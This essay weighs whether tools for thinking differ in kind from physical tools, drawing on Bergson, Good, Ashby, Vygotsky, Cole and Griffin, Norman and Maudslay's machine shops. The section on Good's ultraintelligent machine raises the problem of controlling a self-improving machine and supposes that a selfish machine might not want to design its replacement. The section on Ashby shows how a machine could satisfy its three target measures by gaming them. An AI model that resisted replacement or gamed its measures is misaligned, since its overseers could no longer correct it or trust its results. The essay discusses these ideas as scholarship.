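# Do tools for thinking differ in kind from tools for strength? The argument from recursion and its risks

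## The argument that tools for thinking are a special case

A *physical tool*, such as a crowbar, increases the force, speed, reach or precision with which people act on matter. A *cognitive tool* is an artifact or method that helps a person remember, calculate, reason, design or decide. Examples include shopping lists, writing, slide rules and computer programs. Some tools, such as tape measures, are a bit of both, but there are enough clear cases to start with.

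In 1620 the English philosopher Francis Bacon compared tools for thinking with tools for strength in *Aphorisms on the Interpretation of Nature and the Empire of Man*. He wrote that the hand and the mind can each do little without instruments, and that instruments help the mind much as they help the hand.

Tools for thinking seem to break that symmetry because people design tools by thinking. A tool that improves thinking can therefore help design other tools, including a better version of itself, which a crowbar apparently can't do. This may make cognitive tools different in kind, or they may be ordinary tools with one unusually productive use. The answer matters in practice because a tool that helps design its own replacement might improve faster and faster, and might also change the people who are supposed to direct it.

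### Tools to make tools

In *Creative Evolution* (1907), the French philosopher Henri Bergson proposed that intelligence in its original form is "the faculty of manufacturing artificial objects, especially tools to make tools", and of varying the manufacture without limit. He would have preferred to call our species *Homo faber*, man the maker. This ability to invent, design and improve tools is the *toolmaking faculty*. A person uses it when bending a coat hanger to fish keys out of a drain.

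Bergson contrasted intelligence with instinct. An insect's instruments are parts of its body. They repair themselves and work beautifully right away, but they hardly vary, because a change in the instrument means a change in the species. A manufactured instrument is clumsy and takes effort, but it can take any shape and serve any purpose. Above all, Bergson wrote, "it reacts on the nature of the being that constructs it". It requires its maker to exercise a new function, and it creates a new need for every one it satisfies.

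Bergson was writing about artificial instruments in general, so this is not yet the whole recursion argument. His main example is the steam engine, and he thought the advantage of intelligence over instinct appeared only late, once people began to build machines that build machines. None of this distinguishes tools for thinking from tools for strength.

Bergson comes closer to a distinction in his account of language. A word is an external thing that the mind can take hold of, and because the mind can transfer a word from one object to another, it can also transfer it from objects to its own activity. Words are therefore at least one made thing that intelligence can use to work on itself. Without language, Bergson thought, intelligence would probably have stayed fixed on the material things in front of it.

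### The argument in five steps

With its premises laid out, the case for treating cognitive tools as special goes as follows.

1. People make tools by using their intelligence.
2. Some tools, the cognitive ones, improve the intelligence of the people who use them.
3. Those tools therefore improve the making of tools, their own successors included.
4. Physical tools do not improve the making of their own successors.
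5. So cognitive tools and physical tools differ in kind.

Step 1 is close to true by Bergson's definition. Step 2 is ambiguous. A person can multiply larger numbers with pencil and paper than without, but the old limit returns when the pencil is gone, so it's unclear whether the person's intelligence improved or only the performance of the person and the pencil together.

Step 3 covers fewer tools than it seems to. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) identified the relevant condition, calling a cognitive capacity self-amplifying if increases in it go along with proportionate or greater increases in the ability to create systems that have it. Programming ability is one of his plausible candidates. He thought that many or most of the capacities people care about are not self-amplifying, and he doubted that the capacity to be happy would even rise along with one that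 is. A shopping list helps memory, but remembering what to buy doesn't help anyone design a better list. Step 3 should therefore begin "some of those tools", which is a problem for a conclusion about the whole class.

Step 4 is the easiest of the five to challenge, because a single physical tool that helps to make a better tool of its own type would refute it. Hammers are a candidate, since smiths use them to make other hammers, and so is Bergson's machinery for building machinery.

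A defender can adopt a narrower premise, that physical tools help people carry out a design, while only cognitive tools improve the designer. This premise is better, but it changes the argument. The special property is now how the tool contributes to its successor, by improving the designer's mind, and no longer the fact that it contributes. The defender then has to show why improving the designer matters more than helping to build the successor.

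### The user, the loop and the steering

The statement that cognitive tools are special tends to cover three separate claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. The claims are that these tools act on their users differently from tools for strength, that they contribute to their own production, and that they change the judgment and aims that guide how people use them.

A tool for thinking may amplify what its user does or reorganise it. *Amplification* means getting more output of the same form from a given input, as a megaphone makes the same words louder. *Reorganisation* means changing which steps make up a task and who or what carries them out. A shopper with a list writes at home and reads in the shop instead of remembering, and forgets fewer things even though their memory hasn't improved. The cybernetician Ross Ashby wrote of amplifying intelligence, while the psychologist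 Lev Vygotsky held that signs restructure the mental act. If Vygotsky's description fits better, then "improves intelligence" in step 2 is imprecise.

*More than a tool* (Vacura, 2025) argues for a break in kind on grounds unrelated to recursion. It sorts technologies by how they mediate between people and the world. A dentist feels the tooth at the tip of the probe, and a practised crane operator attends to the load rather than the levers, so both tools work as extensions of the body. Vacura argues that artificial neural networks break with this pattern because they are partly autonomous, opaque to their users and unpredictable in their outputs. But this break separates neural networks from earlier AI systems, which are also cognitive tools, so someone could accept Vacura's argument and still reject step 4.

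The claim about production concerns an *improvement loop*, a process in which a tool helps to make a better version of itself or of the tools that produced it. A carpenter who builds a sturdier workbench on her old one is using such a loop. The economist Robin Hanson described these loops in his 2008 online debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. By his definition, which covers tools of every sort and doesn't mention thought, one type of tool "aids" another if people use the first when improving the second. Tools can aid each other in a circle, and when the circle is short and the aid is strong, they may improve together especially fast. Hanson added that these bursts usually run out quickly, and that at most three in history have lasted long enough to change world economic growth substantially. His nearest real example of a deliberate attempt to create such a loop was the computer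 pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who wanted his team's tools to help the team build better ones.

Two quantities, gain and closure, help in comparing loops. The *gain*, written k, is the size of the next improvement that an improvement makes possible, divided by the size of the first. If a change to the workbench saves the carpenter ten hours and makes possible a further change that saves five, k is 0.5. The loop dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. *Closure* is the share of its inputs that a loop supplies itself. The carpenter's loop has low closure because it supplies the bench, but the timber, the screws and the carpenter all come from outside.

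Whether recursive improvement speeds up depends on the gain, k. With a k of 0.5, each improvement helps to bring about the next one, but the steps still shrink towards nothing. LessWrong's *Recursive self-improvement* overlooks this when it contrasts an agent that merely improves itself, and gets a linear succession of improvements, with an agent that improves its ability to improve, and gets exponentially more at each step.

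A program that ranks designs steers its user by supplying part of her opinion of them, whereas a carpenter's opinion of hammers is still more or less her own after a year of hammering. Relying on the program may also cause *skill loss*, the decline of an ability, or the failure to acquire it, because a tool does the work that would have exercised it. A driver who always follows the phone's directions never learns the town, and so can't tell when the directions are bad.

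Even here, the distinction between the two sorts of tool is not sharp. Bergson observed that people take longer to change themselves than to change their tools, and that a century after the steam engine they were only beginning to feel the depth of the shock. He expected new ideas and feelings to follow. A physical tool can evidently change what people want, though perhaps more slowly and less directly than a program that recommends what to do next.

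Each of these claims could be true without the others. The phone erodes a driver's sense of direction without any loop, and a loop could speed up for years without changing its users' aims.

### What would show a difference in kind

In *Intellect*, the American philosopher Mortimer Adler (2020) compares humans with other animals, but his definitions are precise enough to apply to tools. Two things differ in degree when they share a property and one has more of it, like two runways of unequal length. They differ in kind when one has a property that the other lacks, as a triangle has angles and a circle has none. One such property is enough, and finding more only makes people more certain of the difference. Things that differ in kind can also differ in degree, so a long list of similarities between a slide rule and a crowbar doesn't show whether they differ in kind.

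By this standard, the argument from recursion requires a property that cognitive tools have and physical tools lack entirely. Showing that cognitive tools feed back more strongly, sooner, or with fewer resources would establish only a difference in degree. A k of exactly zero for every physical tool would meet the standard, but a small k would not.

Adler also allowed for an intermediate case, a superficial difference in kind, which results from an underlying difference in degree. Ice, water and steam seem to differ in kind, since people can walk on ice, swim in water and inhale steam, but these differences result from how much the same molecules move. A radical difference in kind has no underlying difference in degree. Adler hesitated to offer any example of a radical difference from physics or from life below the human level, because he expected that someone would find an underlying difference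 in degree.

Improvement loops could easily produce a superficial difference in kind between physical and cognitive tools. A loop with a gain of 0.9 fades and a loop with a gain of 1.1 grows, even though the two gains are close. If the loops that run through physical tools mostly have gains below 1, and some of those that run through cognitive tools have gains above 1, the two classes would behave very differently without being radically different. A superficial difference can still have large practical effects, as when water becomes steam and can drive an engine.

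Bergson had a looser test, which he worked out for plants and animals. He pointed out that no single property separates them, since the sundew is a plant that eats insects, and fungi, which he counted as vegetables, feed as animals do. He proposed to define a group by its tendency to emphasise certain characters more and more as it evolves, provided that the tendency is not an accident. One lathe that helps to make a better lathe refutes step 4 on Adler's test, but on Bergson's it might be an exception, like the sundew, that leaves the grouping intact. The evidence would then have to be historical, showing that cognitive tools have contributed more and more to making their own successors and that physical tools have not. The answer will depend a good deal on which tools and which centuries are counted.

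### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The best-known form of the argument comes from I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with the computing pioneer Alan Turing. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) described a sequence in which people would first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. They would then build one with that of a human baby, at many times the expense, and one with that of the baby Newton for a little more. They would educate this last machine, show it how it was built, and have it design a successor that was bigger and much cheaper to run. Good wrote that science would then develop explosively, meaning far faster than any science ever had. He guessed that this would happen in 1978.

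Good conceded that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought this unlikely. If it did, he hoped that specially bred men and women could bring about an intelligence explosion instead. This shows that he thought the loop depended on the ability to design, whether people or machines had it. Chalmers makes a similar allowance for people with enhanced brains, including those whose minds extend into increasingly sophisticated surroundings.

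Three years later, Good (1965) gave the argument its famous wording in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. The paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and defines it as one "that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man". Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design still better machines. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* reproduces the passage, including this condition.

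This adds a good deal to the five steps. In step 3 the tool helps a human designer, whereas Good's machine is the designer. In his argument, each machine also produces a better one, and people drop out of the process after the first round. That makes it a case of *recursive self-improvement*, an improvement loop in which an AI system does most or all of the work of building its more capable successor. A coding assistant that wrote and tested its own next version, while its makers only signed off, would qualify, but one that just finishes a programmer's lines does not.

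However, Good does not need step 4, and he does not have to deny that lathes make lathes. A difference in kind rather than degree between cognitive and physical tools is neither necessary nor sufficient for his conclusion to be true.

The argument for an intelligence explosion rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Chalmers defends a restricted form of the thesis, but he considers it the most promising premise to challenge. Intelligence might have an upper limit, returns might diminish from one generation to the next, or more intelligent systems might not be better designers. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the philosophical defences of the explosion depend on growth assumptions that lack enough support.

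AI systems now write much of the code at AI companies, which raises the question of where a self-improving system begins and ends. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" in self-improvement is, since something has to generate the signal by which a system counts as improved. If people still supply that signal, the system is not improving entirely by itself.

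Good's condition that the machine be docile is often left out when the passage is quoted. Chalmers's quotation stops just before it, and Salvaggio's stops a sentence earlier. Yet Good was already worried about the machine's aims in 1962, when he wanted machines to be properly "motivated" and noted that a selfish one might not wish to design its own replacement. His remedy was to let it improve itself, for example by growing larger. The 1965 condition is odd because the instructions for controlling the machine are to come from the machine itself. Anyone who follows them has to judge whether they are sound, and by hypothesis the machine is much better at judging that.

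## Whether a tool can amplify thought as a lever amplifies strength

Step 2 of the argument, that cognitive tools improve the intelligence of their users, is easiest to believe by analogy with engines. An engine gives people far more power than their muscles can supply, so perhaps some device could give them far more intelligence than their brains can. *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* (Ashby, 1956) takes this analogy literally and explains how to build the device. If Ashby was right, tools for thinking and tools for strength work on the same principle, and any difference in kind between them must have another source.

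### Ashby's selection amplifier

Ashby compared the intellectual problems of his day with the engineering problems of the Romans. The Romans valued exceptionally strong slaves and, he supposed, sometimes thought of breeding stronger ones. That was the wrong approach, because power increased greatly only when Watt drew on energy from outside the human body. Ashby estimated that a workman in the 1950s had a thousand horsepower available and could supply about a tenth of one horsepower himself. Multiplying an average I.Q. of 100 by the same ratio, ten thousand to one, gives an I.Q. of a million. This figure has little value as a measurement, since an I.Q. score only places a person relative to other people, and Ashby noted that nobody scores above 200. He used it to argue that looking for a Napoleon or an Archimedes to solve society's problems was as misguided as breeding stronger slaves.

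Before amplifying intelligence, Ashby had to define it, and he defined it by its results, as the appropriate selection of answers to problems. In this sense, a genius is unusually good at rejecting ideas. Selection matters because any random process will produce right answers if it runs for long enough. A child who doodles might write cos²x + sin²x = 1 by accident. The equation has 13 symbols, and if each could have been any of 50 letters and signs, 73 binary digits are enough to spell it out. Ashby calculated that the molecules in a cubic centimetre of air, colliding and turning left or right, spell it out more than a hundred thousand times a second. But the doodling child will just as readily write that the sum is 2. Learning mathematics makes the child "not more but less productive", because the wrong versions stop appearing.

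Ashby expected critics to object that a machine selects only what its designer made it select, and so can't do more than the designer could. He compared these critics to medieval engineers, who knew levers, cogs and pulleys and must often have said that no machine gives out more work than a person puts in. They were right about levers. A five-to-one lever multiplies the force applied to it by five, but the other end moves only a fifth as far, so the lever adds no work.

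A factory stoker spends a little energy lifting coal into the furnace, and the coal releases much more when it burns. This breaks no law of physics, because neither stage creates energy, and it lets one man with a shovel keep every wheel in the factory turning.

Ashby wanted designers to do with selection what the stoker does with energy, and use a small selection to set off a large one. A gardener does this by picking a sieve with the right mesh, which then separates all the stones from the soil. In Ashby's best example, he needs a plumber and knows two, Brown and Green. He chooses Green, which is a selection of one bit, and his secretary then finds Green's number among 50,000 others in the telephone directory. Each further bit doubles the number of options that a selection can distinguish, so his one-bit selection has set off one of about 15.6 bits.

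Ashby's problem-solving machine works in the same two stages. Its designers first choose what they want, in his example a society with fewer than 100,000 people unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and a minimum family income above £500 a year. They then connect the machine to the society so that it comes to rest only when a measuring channel shows that these conditions hold. Until then, it keeps feeding random changes into the society. The whole can't settle unless the machine does, so only an arrangement that meets the conditions can persist.

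A small machine of this sort, the Homeostat, already existed. It had four boxes of components that acted on each other, and four needles that showed their state. When the needles left their central positions, the machine changed the settings in the boxes until all four needles were stable at the centre again. It drew the settings from a stock of about 300,000 combinations, which Ashby had taken from a table of random numbers without working out which would succeed.

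Ashby spent the second half of his paper on the worry that random search could not solve a problem as large as an economy. If a solution has a thousand components with a hundred possibilities each, there are 10²⁰⁰⁰ combinations, and no conceivable machine could try them all. But if the machine can settle each component independently, it needs only 100,000 trials, which take a little over a day at one per second. Searching a model of the problem also saves time. Leverrier and Adams found Neptune in a few months with pencil, paper and mathematics, where a search by telescope might have taken a lifetime. Most real problems lie between the hopeless case and the easy one, and Ashby admitted that only a study of the particular problem could show where.

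### Who decides what to select

Ashby's argument shows that a machine can select more finely than its designer, but not that the extra bits make the choice any better. The secretary's 15.6 bits measure how many telephone numbers she passed over to find Green's, and that number would be the same if Green were a terrible plumber. Whether the drain gets mended depends on the single bit that Ashby supplied by choosing Green.

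Selection is also harder to redirect than power. The same engine can lift ore, saw planks or pump water, so it makes sense to say that a workman has a thousand horsepower available without saying what for. The secretary's 15.6 bits are for finding a number in that directory, and could not have been redirected to help Ashby choose between Brown and Green. A more general machine would help, but somebody would still have to supply a new test of what counts as a solution for each new problem.

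In Ashby's social example, the test consists of three numbers, which measure unemployment, violent crime and family poverty. A government could meet the unemployment target by conscripting the unemployed and the poverty target by expelling poor families. If the police stopped recording violent crime, the recorded figure would fall, and that would be enough for the machine, which stops when the measurements meet the test. Ashby acknowledged that naming the conditions is itself a selection from all those people might have named, but he gave no method for making that selection well.

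Ashby did answer a related objection, that no machine can surpass its maker, in a paper on whether a mechanical chess player can outplay its designer. According to the introduction to *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, a chapter of his collected papers, he argued that a machine can end up with more design than its designer put in, because it also gains information from its own experience. This is a good reply to that objection, but experience of playing chess can only make a machine better at winning and can't show it whether winning was the right goal.

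People also decide what an engine is used for, such as what a factory makes. That decision takes no strength, so leaving it to people doesn't make the engine an incomplete amplifier of strength. But choosing a goal takes thought, so an intelligence amplifier that leaves the choice entirely to its user fails to amplify part of what it was meant to, and perhaps the most important part.

### Bruner's amplifiers and Vygotsky's knot

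The psychologist Jerome Bruner used the word "amplifier" for something that changes the person more. In *Studies in Cognitive Growth* (1966), he proposed that people grow by internalising their culture's ways of acting, imagining and symbolising, which amplify their powers. Mathematics is one such amplifier. Using it requires certain reasoning skills, and a person who has learned them can use a range of technology that is useless to everyone else.

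Running an engine doesn't make a stoker stronger. Ashby likewise thought that the people who built his amplifier could be "quite averagely human", and he didn't expect them to change. Bruner, however, expected cultural amplifiers to have a lasting effect on their users' minds. He and Patricia Greenfield wrote in 1969 that cultures with technologies such as writing and mathematical notation will "push cognitive growth better, earlier, and longer than others", a prediction that the education researcher Roy Pea later discussed. If Bruner was right, step 2 is true in its strong form, and a tool for thinking can make its user more intelligent even when they aren't using it.

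Bruner had drawn on the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who described the same tools quite differently. Vygotsky (1930), in *The Instrumental Method in Psychology*, listed language, counting, algebra, writing, diagrams, maps and blueprints as psychological tools. His simplest example is a knot in a handkerchief. Someone who has to connect Tuesday with the dentist can rely on a direct association between the two. If she ties a knot, she uses two associations instead, one from Tuesday to the knot and another from the knot to the dentist. The result is the same, and each new link is an ordinary product of the brain, but her arrangement of them is artificial.

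Ivan Pavlov compared the cortex to a telephone exchange that makes temporary connections as they are needed. In *On Signs*, Vygotsky objected that an explanation of a knot tied as a reminder must also include the operator, because a person made that connection on purpose. He and his colleagues had watched children learn to make such connections. They gave a child a task of remembering, comparing or choosing that was slightly too hard, with an irrelevant object nearby, and under certain conditions the child started to use the object as a sign.

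Vygotsky wanted to study signs by analogy with the tools of labour, but he thought the analogy had a limit. Tools are directed outward, at the things people work on, while signs are directed inward, at the behaviour of their user or of somebody else. A hammer changes the nail, whereas a knot tied as a reminder of a dentist's appointment changes only what the person who tied it does. In *On Signs* he criticised John Dewey for calling language the tool of tools, which he thought erased this difference. He also wrote that the two activities are so unlike that even their devices can't be of the same nature.

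Vygotsky made a separate claim about reorganisation, which is easily confused with his claim about direction. A sign brings new operations into a task, makes some of the old ones unnecessary, and changes the order and duration of the rest. He wrote that signs rebuild behaviour just as a technical tool rebuilds the operations of labour. By his account, then, signs and hammers both reorganise what people do, but they differ in what they act on.

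### The sixth-grader's pencil

Michael Cole, an American psychologist who had trained under Vygotsky's colleague Alexander Luria, began to doubt the word "amplifier" when he read a dissertation by the anthropologist Joseph Berland on the children of travelling entertainers and artisans in Pakistan. Berland explained the children's good results on some tests of perception and reasoning by the "cultural amplifiers" in their upbringing. Cole admired the study but was uncomfortable with the term, which he had used himself in an article with Bruner. He and Peg Griffin criticised the term in *The Social Foundations of Language and Thought* (1980), a volume in Bruner's honour edited by the psychologist David Olson.

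An electronic amplifier turns a weak 60-hertz oscillation into a strong 60-hertz oscillation, and any other change means the amplifier is faulty. Cole and Griffin asked whether a pencil amplifies memory in this way. A sixth-grader with a pencil can remember a much longer list of words than a college student without one. If we count only the words, the pencil has made her memory far more powerful. But the student rehearses the words and tries to retrieve them, while the child writes them down and reads them back, so she is not doing a stronger version of what the student does. Cole and Griffin concluded that the pencil had restructured the activity rather than amplified a fixed mental capacity.

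They took the idea from Luria, who denied that a mental function is the work of a single organ. Breathing always has to get oxygen into the blood, but if the diaphragm stops working, the muscles between the ribs can take over. Remembering a list likewise has a fixed result that several combinations of skills can produce, and a pencil makes a new combination possible. The cognitive scientist Edwin Hutchins later adopted this account. In *Cognitive Artifacts* (1999), he wrote that such artifacts seem to amplify human abilities when one looks only at the product.

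None of this refutes Ashby, who cared only about the output. Cole and Griffin allowed that a tool can amplify the product of an activity while reorganising the activity itself. They ended by describing how they had written their essay, with much rereading, rewriting and talking. They thought reading and writing hadn't amplified their power to produce papers, though perhaps the product was better, and they left readers to judge that. The same distinction applies to Ashby's stoker. Shovelling coal is nothing like turning a factory's wheels by hand, so by the electronic definition the furnace doesn't amplify his strength but replaces one way of turning the wheels with another.

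The word matters more for Bruner's claim, and for step 2. If tools amplify a single capacity, it makes sense to ask how much of it a person or a culture has. Even Luria, who studied people in Central Asia in the early 1930s and held that social change had altered the structure of their thinking, described this as a transition from the sensory to the rational, which sounds a lot like a ranking. Soviet critics attacked him and Vygotsky for implying that whole classes of people thought primitively. If tools instead reorganise thinking, "more intelligent" is incomplete without a named task, because the same tool may help with one task and hinder another.

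### When a notation changes the task

Norman, in *The Power of Representation*, pointed out that addition is easier in Roman numerals than in modern ones. To add 306 and 238, one writes CCCVI and CCXXXVIII side by side, sorts the letters, and exchanges groups of small ones for larger ones. The result is DXXXXIIII, or 544, and one can reach it without knowing what 6 plus 8 is. A child who uses modern numerals has to learn ten digits, 45 sums, the meaning of each digit's position and the rule for carrying. But multiplying 306 by 238 in Roman numerals is very hard. So no single number can express how much one notation amplifies a person's arithmetic compared with the other.

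Norman, a cognitive scientist, also showed how a change of notation can remove the mental work from a task altogether. In the game of 15, two players take turns to pick digits from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three digits that add up to 15 wins. Suppose one player has 8, 4 and 5, and the other has 2 and 3 and is about to move. Most people need some effort to see that the second player must take 6. If the digits are written in a square, with 4, 9, 2 in the top row, 3, 5, 7 in the middle and 8, 1, 6 at the bottom, every straight line of three adds up to 15. The game is then noughts and crosses, and the first player is plainly one square away from completing a diagonal. The second player can now find the right move without doing any arithmetic, though their skill at arithmetic hasn't changed.

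The version with sums is easier for a computer, because in the other version it has to work out which squares lie on a line. The benefit of a notation therefore depends on the user as well as the task. Norman's general view was that an artifact improves performance by changing the task, while the person's own capability stays the same.

Rearranging information can make a practical task easier. After a mild stroke, an 81-year-old man who was still working full time went home with a list of six medicines, each with its own instructions, such as one tablet every twelve hours or one before meals. He had trouble remembering which pills to take and which he had already taken. The psychologist Ruth Day rearranged the list as a grid, with the medicines in rows and the times of day in columns. Norman recounts that people in her experiments found the grid easier to use and interpreted it more accurately.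 To find out what to take at lunch, they could look down one column instead of interpreting six instructions.

Reorganisation can also change the goals of a task, which Ashby's designers set before the machine starts. In *Beyond Amplification*, Pea (1985) argued that computers change what people do rather than merely amplify it, so educators have to reconsider what they value. He developed the argument in *Cognitive Technologies for Mathematics Education* (1987). One of his examples is AlgebraLand, a program in which students choose algebraic operations and the computer carries them out. Its developers saw it as an amplifier that let students explore a problem faster, but Pea thought that measures of speed and efficiency could miss the more profound changes. Students who use the program practise choosing strategies but get little practice at manipulating equations, so a school that adopts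 it has to decide which of these skills it was trying to teach.

Calculators raise the same question about long division, which Pea considered unnecessary once they were available. People try out a tool, discover new uses for it, and revise both the tool and their reasons for using it. These changes may not be improvements. Norman warned that people tend to forget whatever a representation omits, or give it little weight. After a few years of watching three numbers, users of Ashby's machine might well come to define a good society by those numbers alone.

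### Fork lifts, bows and rifles

In a 1976 passage that Cole and Griffin discuss, Olson observed that what a person can lift depends less on muscle size than on whether the culture has mules, pulleys and fork lifts. He added that the processes that go into an act of strength differ from machine to machine. Olson meant this to support the idea that culture reorganises thinking, but it also shows that physical tools reorganise work. This undermines the use of reorganisation as the property that Adler's test for a difference in kind requires, because that property would have to be peculiar to cognitive tools.

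A forklift driver raises a pallet by steering, moving a control and watching the forks. Someone with a rope and pulley raises it by pulling down. Neither is doing a stronger version of bending down and lifting. Pea made the same observation about the plough, which changes the actions that farming requires as well as their speed. Even a crowbar, which does multiply force, requires its user to find a gap and something to lever against.

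Cognitive tools sometimes amplify thought in nearly the same way a lever amplifies strength. A company that runs the same search program on twice as many computers gets about twice as many trials an hour, without changing anyone's job. The distinction between amplification and reorganisation is therefore useful for describing what a tool does, but it doesn't separate cognitive tools from physical ones.

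Cole and Griffin used their own comparison with physical tools against Bruner's stronger claim. If two groups of hunters are equally good at finding deer, but one has bows and the other has rifles, the group with rifles will shoot more deer. No one would infer that its members have more "killing ability" when empty-handed. Yet psychologists who studied the effects of schooling and literacy usually took the tools away and then looked for greater mental ability.

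Using a tool may leave a person with a skill that lasts without it. Hunters with bows have to get closer to the deer than hunters with rifles, so they may learn to stalk better, and they keep that skill when the bow is at home. Some cognitive tools are complementary in this way, while others compete with the skill and weaken it. But the evidence that Cole and Griffin collected suggests that much of the benefit of literacy is available only while people are using the tool. In an experiment by Ward and Jenkins (1965), people had to judge whether seeding clouds causes rain. Fewer than one in five reached the right conclusion when they saw the evidence one case at a time, but almost everyone did when they saw the totals in a two-by-two table.

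Cole and Griffin also mention work in Liberia on a common memory error. People who hear that the canary is in the cage and that the cage is on the table often believe later that they heard "the canary is on the table", which they only inferred. Literate and illiterate adults made such errors equally often. A few tasks can't rule out a general effect of literacy on the mind, and Cole and Griffin accepted that some of its effects extend beyond reading and school, but they found no good reason to assume a general effect. Step 2 is therefore safer as a claim about what people can do while using the tools.

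### How much of the inward and outward difference survives

Vygotsky's claim about direction holds up better than the claim about reorganisation. Physical tools do change their users, as he acknowledged when he wrote that people change their own nature by changing the nature around them. But a crowbar can open a crate without changing its user's mind or habits, whereas a knot tied as a reminder fails if it doesn't affect anyone's behaviour. Signs have to work through a person's behaviour, which makes them different in kind from physical tools by Adler's standard.

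However, the difference between physical and psychological tools lies in how they are used, and one object can be both. Vygotsky was clear that an object becomes a psychological tool through its use, not through properties like the hardness of steel. Hutchins cites a study of bartending students who learned to remember an order of several drinks by the shapes of the glasses and their positions on the bar. The glasses held the drinks and recorded the order at the same time. A crowbar left against the front door as a reminder to return it to a neighbour is used as a sign, and it is used as a physical tool when the neighbour opens a crate with it.

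The difference also doesn't cover the machines that matter most to the argument from recursion. Ashby's problem-solver is clearly a cognitive tool, since it searches for solutions and rejects the bad ones. But it is connected directly to the thing it is meant to correct, rather than working through a user's mind, and the needles of the Homeostat return to the centre whether or not anyone is looking. Hutchins noted that computers are unusual among cognitive artifacts because they may mimic some human thinking as well as reorganise it. In Vygotsky's terms, Good's ultraintelligent machine would be closer to a hammer than to a knot, because it does the designing itself.

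That leaves the narrower premise that physical tools help carry out a design and only cognitive tools improve the designer. It would be more accurate to say that cognitive tools improve the process of designing, since a pencil changes the steps an architect goes through but leaves her mind as it was. Signs can clearly improve this process, and can lead to better signs. The anthropologist Jack Goody, whom Cole and Griffin discuss at length, studied early written lists and found that someone who sorts words into classes has to decide whether dew belongs to the heavens or to the earth. Such decisions expose contradictions in the classification, which people resolve by inventing more complex systems. But a tool that acts only on matter can also change the steps of designing. An engineer who gets a machine that cuts a trial part in an hour may test five shapes where she used to calculate one.

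## Physical tools that make better physical tools

Step 4 of the argument from recursion is the claim that physical tools do not improve the making of their own successors. Machine shops are the obvious place to check this, because people there use machines to make parts for machines. A tool can contribute a lot or a little to its successor, so for each case it helps to ask what goes in, what comes out, and what people still supply.

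### Maudslay's screws

A lathe spins a bar of metal while a tool cuts it. To cut a screw thread, the tool also has to move along the bar at a steady rate. Around 1800, the London engineer Henry Maudslay built lathes in which another screw, the lead screw, drove the tool. Any error in the lead screw would reappear in the screws the lathe cut, so he needed an accurate screw before he could make accurate screws.

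Earlier mechanics had cut large screws by hand. A 1916 history, reproduced in Today in Science History's *Henry Maudslay*, describes a Birmingham workman who wrapped marked paper round a seven-foot cylinder, punched the lines through it, and removed the metal between them with a chisel and file. Maudslay instead pressed a hard, crescent-shaped knife at an angle into a turning cylinder of wood, tin or brass. The slanted edge made the cylinder creep forward as it turned, and a pointed tool cut the thread. The knife's angle set the thread's spacing, so this machine needed no lead screw.

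Maudslay made hundreds of screws in this way and built a lathe around the best of them. A soft screw makes a poor permanent part, but this one only had to last long enough to guide the lathe as it cut a lead screw in harder steel, as the Science Museum Group's *Machine-Screw thread making tool, by Henry Maudslay* explains.

He then found a way to cut many different threads with a single lead screw by connecting it to the bar through interchangeable gears. His lathe of about 1800 had a lead screw with 30 threads to the inch and 28 gears with 15 to 50 teeth. If a 15-tooth gear on the bar drives a 50-tooth gear on the lead screw, the lead screw makes three-tenths of a turn for each turn of the bar and moves the tool a hundredth of an inch. The new screw therefore has 100 threads to the inch, more than three times as many as the lead screw.

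Better screws also led to better measurement. James Nasmyth, who went to work for Maudslay in 1829, described one such screw in his autobiography, which anvilfire reproduces. It was five feet long, with 50 threads to the inch, and people used it to mark scales for astronomical instruments with divisions visible only under a microscope. Another fine screw moved the jaws of Maudslay's bench micrometer, which he nicknamed the Lord Chancellor because it settled all disputes. The micrometer could detect differences of a thousandth of an inch.

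Maudslay's firm built nearly all its own lathes. It also made steam engines, and about 1830 Maudslay built a lathe that could bore engine cylinders ten feet across. Grace's Guide, an online history of British industry, records that he bought a small steam engine in 1806 to drive his workshop machinery. So machine tools helped to make steam engines, which in turn drove machine tools.

People still brought in the iron, chose the best screws, filed the surfaces that the machines could not finish, and provided some of the power. Every apprentice in the fitting shop had to take a turn at a lathe with a hand wheel like a ship's, partly to build up his right arm.

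### Three plates and no standard

Machines also need flat surfaces for their parts to slide on. A workman can check a surface against a standard plate, but whoever makes the first standard has nothing flat to check it against. Joseph Whitworth, another of Maudslay's former workmen, usually gets the credit for the solution, which he presented in 1840. Nasmyth reported that Maudslay's men already used it, and he believed it was a very old trick.

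The method in Holtzapffel's *Instructions For Originating Straight Edges And Trial Plates Or Planometers* starts with three iron plates, A, B and C. The workman files each as flat as he can, checking it with a straight-edge. He then smears one plate with red pigment and oil and rubs another against it. The pigment marks where they touch, and he scrapes metal off those high spots until the plates fit all over.

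Two plates can fit together without being flat, because a shallow dome fits a shallow bowl. Suppose A starts with a bulge of four thousandths of an inch in the middle and B with a bulge of two thousandths. The third plate exposes and removes the error as follows.

1. The workman scrapes the middles of A and B equally until the two plates fit. This takes three thousandths off each, so A still bulges by one and B is now hollow by one.
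2. He scrapes C until it fits A, which makes C hollow by one as well.
3. He tries C against B. Both are hollow, so they touch only around the edges and leave a gap of two thousandths in the middle.
4. He scrapes the edges of B and C equally until they fit each other. Since they had the same error, both are now flat.
5. He tries A against B, finds the bulge that remains on A, and scrapes it off.

Real scraping is never this exact, so he has to repeat the comparisons, using each plate in turn as what Holtzapffel called the "arbiter" of the other two.

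Three plates are enough to eliminate domes and bowls, as a little algebra shows. Let a, b and c be the heights of the bulges on plates A, B and C, with a hollow counting as negative. A fits B when a + b = 0, and A fits C when a + c = 0, so b and c must both equal −a. If B also fits C, then b + c = 0, so −2a = 0 and all three heights are zero.

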